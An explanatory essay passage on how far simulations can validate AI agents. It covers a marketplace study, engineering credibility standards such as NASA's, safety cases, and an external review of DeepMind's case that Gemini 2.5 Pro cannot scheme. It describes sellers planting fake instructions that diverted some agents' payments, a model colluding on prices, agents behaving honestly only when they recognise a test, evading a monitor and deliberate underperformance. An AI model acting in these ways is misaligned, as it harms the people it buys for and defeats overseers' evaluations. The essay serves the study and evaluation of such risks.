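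According to Larooij and Törnberg, older agent-based models earned trust either because they were carefully calibrated or because, like Axelrod's, they were so simple that a reader could understand exactly why the pattern arose. Simulations built on language models have so far had neither advantage, since they are hard to calibrate and nobody can fully explain what a single agent does. This seems a fair verdict on the studies they reviewed, though it covers only what researchers had done by early 2025, not what the method could achieve with more runs and better data.

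### When the AI agents are the subject

Much of this criticism does not apply when the question is about AI agents themselves. A researcher who wants to know how 100 copies of a purchasing agent behave in one market can run the real agents, with the same weights and scaffold, and does not need to ask whether they resemble people. Larooij and Törnberg left out simulations in which agents merely carry out tasks, so their figures do not measure how well such work is done.

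Running the real agents also removes one source of equifinality, because modellers do not have to guess the agents' rules from their behaviour. The rest of the model still needs validating. In a simulated market, this includes how buyers search, how quickly messages arrive, which agents take part and how many there are of each. Any people in the market are still simulated, so the doubts about believable but unchecked behaviour fully apply to them.

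Validation is also difficult because results from one mix of agents may not carry over to another. A market with five sellers, each of which could run any of ten models, has 2,002 possible combinations. Claude Opus 5 colluded in the simulated vending-machine market and its successor did not, so one software update could change how a whole market behaves.

### An experiment with 400 agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is among the larger studies of this kind. Language models bought for customers or sold for businesses, in markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were fictional building contractors and Mexican restaurants. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched, wrote to businesses, received offers and paid for one. Each experiment had five runs.

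The customer got something of value only if the purchase met every requirement. For customer *i* and purchase *j*, the benefit was

*U*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢ × *F*ᵢⱼ − *P*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is what a satisfactory purchase is worth to the customer, *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the purchase meets all the requirements and 0 if it does not, and *P*ⱼ is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V*ᵢ at twice the average price of the items. An order for items that cost 20 dollars on average is therefore worth 40. Buying the right meal for 18 dollars brings a benefit of 22, and buying the wrong one for 15 dollars brings a loss of 15.

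Because the market was invented, the best possible result could be calculated and compared with what the agents achieved. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that maximum when the search tool gave each agent the three businesses that matched best, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

Showing customers 100 search results instead of three also reduced their total benefit, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models wrote to only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this did not improve its results.

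The order in which offers arrived had the largest effect. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, where the third offer won 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this preference for first offers explains part of the harm from longer lists. An agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

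Some businesses also tried to cheat by using invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable. The fake instructions often led these three models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

It would have been hard to get these findings by testing one agent alone, because the order in which offers arrive depends on the other agents. For the same reason, the findings depend on how the simulation handles time. The outcome of Axelrod's model changed with the order in which villages acted, and a market whose buyers take the first offer should be at least as sensitive to which seller answers first. In a real market, that order would depend on each firm's servers and on how long its agent deliberates.

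Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might compete to answer quickly instead of offering better food or lower prices. This is a plausible inference, but no such race took place in the simulation because the agents did not learn from one round to the next. The AI models behind the agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be less likely to favor quick replies.

### How much a run of a whole market can show

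Agents in a simulated market influence one another, so a run with 400 agents counts as only one observation of whether the whole market fails. If five runs produce no price spiral, spirals could still occur in up to 45% of runs, by the same calculation as for single agents. Showing with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than 1% would take about 300 runs without one, and each run involves hundreds of agents exchanging messages. Testing all 2,002 combinations of sellers that thoroughly would take about 600,000 runs.

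Simple rules can help researchers choose which simulations to run. A researcher could measure how each AI seller responds to a rival's price, describe that response as a fixed percentage, and multiply the percentages for each pair of sellers to find the pairs most likely to set off a price spiral. The compute-heavy runs with real agents could then focus on those pairs. This method would miss agents whose response changes during a negotiation, so some runs should still use randomly chosen pairs.

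None of this shows how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with calculated baselines, such as a buyer who always picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, and not with agents that real customers were using. A company that runs an online marketplace could make that comparison by recording how often customers' agents accept the first offer and checking whether the share falls within the simulated range for the same models. Because of equifinality, the company would learn more if it also changed a rule, for example by holding back all offers for a minute and delivering them together, both in the simulation and for a random part of the real market. If customers then did better by about the same amount in both, the simulation would have passed the kind of test that a regulator or a platform needs, but only for that rule and that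 mix of agents.

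## The standards of evidence that simulation can meet

A simulation that correctly predicts the effect of one rule change may still be wrong about the next. Philosophers disagree about how much trust such successes justify. Engineers and regulators cannot wait for them to agree, so several industries have written standards for deciding when a simulation is good enough.

### Partial confirmation and reliable processes

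In the early 1990s, the US government was using computer models to assess whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify such a model. By "verify" they meant showing that a model is true, not just that it meets a specification. They argued that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where everything relevant is known and fixed. A groundwater model is open because it depends on rock properties that geologists have measured in only a few places and on assumptions that may not hold at another site.

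A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct. A woman may say she will stay at home if it rains, but a visitor who finds her at home can't conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a wrong model can make correct predictions, either because different models can produce the same output (equifinality) or because two errors in the model cancel out unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues therefore speak only of confirmation, which grows with the number and variety of successful predictions but is always partial. They expected the same to be true of many artificial intelligence models.

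Their argument applies to only part of an AI test. The agent in a sandbox is an exact copy of the deployed agent, so if it lies to a simulated seller, the agent did produce that lie, even if the seller is unrealistic. Predicting how it will treat real sellers, however, requires a model of an open system. A thousand honest negotiations in the sandbox could come from an honest agent or from one that recognises tests and is honest only during them.

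If this argument were a reason to reject simulations, it would also be a reason to reject the prediction that a bridge will stand next year, which nobody can verify in this sense either. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general claim about the natural world is certain, and they recommend describing how accurately a model fits the data instead of declaring it valid. In practice, how much confirmation a simulation needs depends on the decision it informs.

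Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, address a different worry. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Long computations are unavoidably opaque, because no human could check every step. Durán and Formanek answer that people can still be justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

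- **Verification and validation**, in the engineers' sense.
- **Robustness analysis**, in which researchers build several models with different structures and see whether all of them give the same result.
- **A history** of successes and failures with similar simulations.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider weak on its own.

People also need reasons to trust each of these sources, and Durán and Formanek leave open where this chain of reasons ends.

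Few AI sandboxes would do well by these criteria. OpenAI's replays of real conversations have the beginnings of a track record, because the company compared its forecasts with what happened after release. A newly built sandbox for a purchasing agent has no track record. The firm could try a robustness analysis by having three language models play the sellers and changing how the negotiations are organised. If the agent lied about equally often in every version, the result would be less likely to come from a quirk of one simulated seller. But an agent that recognised every version as a test might behave well in all of them, so agreement among simulations cannot rule out a fault they share.

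Humphreys also objected that a good average is not enough, because a single serious error can destroy trust in an otherwise accurate system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software was reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked on every flight, but on Ariane 5 a velocity was too large for the format used to store it.

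Durán replies that such an error shows that a reason for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Ariane 4's record was a good reason to trust the software on Ariane 4's flight path, but not on a different one. People can often respond by narrowing the claim, for example by relying on a face recognition program only for uncovered faces. Durán also allows that a system may still count as reliable if a serious error comes from a random fault. An error that recurs when someone repeats the run is probably systematic.

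Repeating the run is a poor test for language models because their outputs are partly random. If an agent with a 1% chance of inventing a quote in a certain negotiation does so once, it will probably not do so on the second try, even though the 1% chance is a stable property of the agent. Reliability in Durán and Formanek's sense also leaves out how harmful errors are. If one negotiation in 100,000 leads to a loss of $10 million, the agent succeeds 99.999% of the time but still loses an average of $100 per negotiation.

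### How regulated fields set the standard

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system cannot assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Regulated fields have turned this duty into procedures in which engineers first work out how much harm a misleading simulation could do, and then how much evidence the simulation needs.

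NASA wrote its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had estimated the damage from a piece of foam using a model based on tests of far smaller pieces. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), rates each use of a simulation on two scales. Consequence is how bad the results of a wrong decision could be, and influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation, given the other evidence.

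| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Simulations in the red boxes are clear candidates for the whole standard. For those in the yellow boxes, managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of it to apply. Those in the green boxes have no pressing need for it.

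The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical devices. Manufacturers may support an application with simulations, and FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a framework for judging them according to risk. FDA (2023) defines credibility as trust in a model's predictive capability. The framework relies heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). V&V 40 adapted several concepts from NASA's standard, according to NASA (2026).

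Under V&V 40, a manufacturer states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then rates the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and sets a goal for each kind of evidence in proportion to that risk. For example, a simulation of how much a pump damages red blood cells needs stronger support if the pump will assist a patient's heart for months than if it will run for a few hours during surgery.

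The FDA's framework covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, so it would not apply to a seller played by a language model. NASA's 2026 handbook is more flexible, describing the agency's standard as suitable for most AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but less suitable for other uses of AI, such as chatbots and note-taking. A simulated seller is a chatbot, but it is used to predict how real sellers respond, so NASA's standard seems to fit. However, according to the handbook, users may be unable to inspect such a model or the data behind it.

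Authorities that approve automated vehicles accept some simulated tests because nobody could stage every dangerous traffic situation on a track. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer that uses simulation to show that the tool is valid for the scenario in question and how well its results match physical tests. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is more detailed. Manufacturers have to demonstrate five properties of their simulation tools:

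- capability: what the tools can model, and the risks of relying on them;
- accuracy: how well they reproduce measured data;
- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound;
- usability: what training and management their users need;
- fitness for purpose: whether they suit the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive.

They must also document the range of conditions under which they validated the tools. Validation on dry motorways, for example, would not support a claim about icy village streets.

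### NASA's standard applied to a sandbox test

Suppose the firm wants to let its purchasing agent negotiate without an employee reading every message. It plans to justify this with a sandbox test of the claim that the agent lies in fewer than one in 1,000 negotiations over office supplies.

The firm first rates the consequence of being wrong as "moderate", because a lie could lead to a lost supplier or a legal dispute. It then rates the sandbox's influence, which is "controlling" if the firm has no experience with this agent or a similar one and no other simulation. In that case, the test falls in a red box.

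Evidence from outside the sandbox can reduce the sandbox's influence on the decision. If the firm has plenty of data on a similar agent dealing with similar sellers, the influence drops to "significant" and the box is yellow. If it has some results from this agent with real sellers, for example from a supervised trial, the influence drops to "minor" and the box is green. More work on the simulated sellers can't reduce the influence.

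For a red or yellow test, the firm then rates how well it built the sandbox. NASA uses five factors, each with a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A typical sandbox might receive these ratings:

| Factor | What the firm has done | Level | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Based the sellers on old emails and kept informal notes on the sources | 1 | Formal records for most data, with estimated uncertainties |
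| Verification | Documented checks of every feature, including prices, stock and payments | 2 | Rigorous checks of the whole simulator, with all important errors within limits |
| Validation | Compared the main results with data from a similar market | 2 | A good match with real sellers in representative conditions |
| Technical review | Asked colleagues to look it over | 1 | A formal internal review |
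| Process management | Followed an informal process | 1 | A formal process |

A factor reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA also advises against combining the five ratings, so well-tested code cannot make up for unrealistic sellers. If the firm decided beforehand that validation must reach level 3, this sandbox is not good enough, however many honest negotiations it records.

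After the runs, the firm has to assess separately whether it used the sandbox for its intended purpose, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are, and how much they change when the assumptions do. It reports this assessment with the results, including any assumption it violated. For example, if some sellers in the trial asked to speak by telephone and the sandbox handles only email, the firm should report that.

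None of these factors covers whether the tested system recognises that it is in a simulation. NASA had little reason to include such a factor, because a fuel tank does not behave differently when simulated. Anyone using the standard for AI agents would have to add a sixth factor, with its own levels, for evaluation awareness.

### Five claims in order of strength

The evidence a firm needs also depends on what it wants to claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, makes this explicit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, and ties every claim to a particular system, task and environment. For claims about failures, a simpler ranking is enough:

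| Claim | Evidence required | Can simulation alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One recorded run, judged correctly | Yes |
| One model is safer than another | The same tests for both, enough runs, and similar distortion for both | For the tests, yes; for real use, only if the order carries over |
| A rate holds for stated uses | Representative inputs, a judge with known errors, and a comparison with real use | No |
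| A rare severe failure stays below a bound | All of the above, plus very large samples or evidence from the system's design | No |
| A failure never happens | A proof, or a run of every possible case | Only if there are few enough cases to run |

To claim that a failure exists, testers mainly have to rule out their own mistakes. For example, if a faulty simulator gave the agent two different prices for the same soda, the agent might have quoted a false price by mistake rather than lied. Testers should also check whether the situation could arise in real use, because a lie is harmless if the agent would tell it only in response to an email it could never receive.

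An unrealistic simulation can still give correct comparisons between agents. If two agents lie at rates *r*_A and *r*_B in real use, and the sandbox reproduces a share *k* of those lies, the measured rates are *k* *r*_A and *k* *r*_B, so their ratio is correct even if nobody knows *k*. But *k* may differ between the agents. Suppose agent A lies in 1% of real negotiations but often recognises tests, so only a fifth of its lies appear in the sandbox and its measured rate is 0.2%. Agent B lies in 0.5% of real negotiations and seldom recognises tests, so four-fifths of its lies appear and its measured rate is 0.4%. A then appears more honest in the test, although it lies twice as often in real use. Rankings do fail in practice, as they often did with OpenAI's difficult prompts.

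A claim about a rate has to allow for the simulation's typical error. If earlier forecasts from the same sandbox were up to three times too low, a firm that needs a real rate below one in 1,000 should aim for a measured rate below one in 3,000. By the rule of three, it then needs about 9,000 negotiations without a lie instead of 3,000. Without earlier forecasts to compare with real use, the firm does not know what margin to add.

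The realism of a simulation is almost impossible to check for rare, severe failures. A sandbox meant to estimate a one-in-a-million failure has to include the situations that cause it, which may be so rare that nobody has seen them. Evidence from the design is more useful here. For example, the payment program caps the total cost of bad purchases at 500 dollars, although it does not make them rarer.

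To show that a failure never happens, a firm whose agent receives free text needs a proof, since it cannot run every case.

### From test results to a safety case

A decision to use an AI system usually depends on several such claims. A safety case sets out the claims and the reasons for believing them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of facts such as test or simulation results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

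The firm's safety case might have as its main claim that the agent can buy office supplies without an employee approving each message. Three narrower claims would support it:

- The agent cannot spend more than 500 dollars. The evidence is a proof about the payment program and an inspection of how the firm set up its bank account.
- The agent cannot send out the confidential supplier list. The evidence is a proof about its permissions.
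- The agent lies in fewer than one in 1,000 negotiations. The evidence is the sandbox test and the trial with real sellers.

The claim about lying needs an argument that the sandbox resembles real use. A reviewer would then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, the agent may have recognised the sandbox, or the judge may have missed true but misleading statements.

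Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers work from a specification, and their safety case stays largely the same until the design changes. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to measure it against, so they compare it with an existing system. A firm that rents its model may not know when the supplier updates it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking safety cases to ongoing measurements. The firm could, for instance, withdraw the claim about lying after each update until it repeats the tests.

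### A review of DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case by Phuong and colleagues, who argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers. They claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them. They reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

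*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately. They then worked out for themselves how an AI inside Google could cause severe harm, rated the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases (structured arguments against the original).

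The reviewers found that the main claim was too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the tested system included the tools and memory that employees would use with the model.

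The reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. These examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest, because both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate concealment, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single approved change can cause severe harm, so a scheming AI might have to escape notice only once.

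DeepMind also reasoned that if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe, so it needed to show only that one was missing. The reviewers replied that a model's environment can make up for a missing ability. For example, an employee might give a coding agent documents that describe the company's network, or permissions far broader than its task requires. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that both abilities are missing, so that the case would still hold if one of the two findings were wrong.

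The reviewers weighed the tests by considering how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers, because such estimates are subjective and the tests overlap. A failed test is weak evidence that an ability is missing if the test overlooks many ways of using that ability, as with a red team that finds nothing.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. They considered only two of the five stealth tests informative, one about covering up tracks and one about getting past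 a monitor. DeepMind also had no argument to rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

The reviewers' broadest objection is that they, like Butler and Finelli, know of no way to show by observing behaviour alone that severe failures are as rare as one in a billion. They also want evidence about how DeepMind develops and oversees its models, as regulators require in aviation and medicine.

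The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve the model or had published it only as research. They applied the stricter standard suited to an approval. They praised the case as unusually explicit, and DeepMind had acknowledged many of the weaknesses they listed. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than a failing by DeepMind.

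### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case can be sound even if the person relying on it doesn't understand it. This has become more likely now that AI can write long, coherent documents and companies are under pressure to release models quickly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding.

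Their method adds two documents to a safety case. One of these, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, is based on evidence, and agrees with outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are "true enough". A simulated seller, for example, is a simplification that may be true enough for comparing two agents but not for estimating how often one of them will lie.

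In the other document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. The claim covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how the decision has been framed. For each of these, the decision-maker must show they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list in the statement what they do not understand and state whether it matters.

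Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Using the method led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents. They devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only read it. Simulation could help with the part of the tests that covers prediction. A manager could write down what the purchasing agent will do if sellers start asking for proof of competing quotes, then compare the prediction with a sandbox run.

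### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security lists simulations among the possible evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks, red teaming, models with planted flaws, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

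Companies that sign this chapter commit to three standards for their evaluations. Internal validity means that a result reflects what happened in the test rather than a mistake in the method. External validity means that the result is a good indication of how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result. The companies also agree to make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms, and to take account of how people will use it. In most cases, they must also involve independent evaluators.

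Before releasing a model, a company has to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed. The report also has to describe foreseeable conditions in which this reasoning would no longer hold. This report resembles a safety case. But the code has no equivalent of NASA's levels for validation, so each company has to decide how closely its simulations must match real use, and the AI Office has to judge whether the match is close enough.
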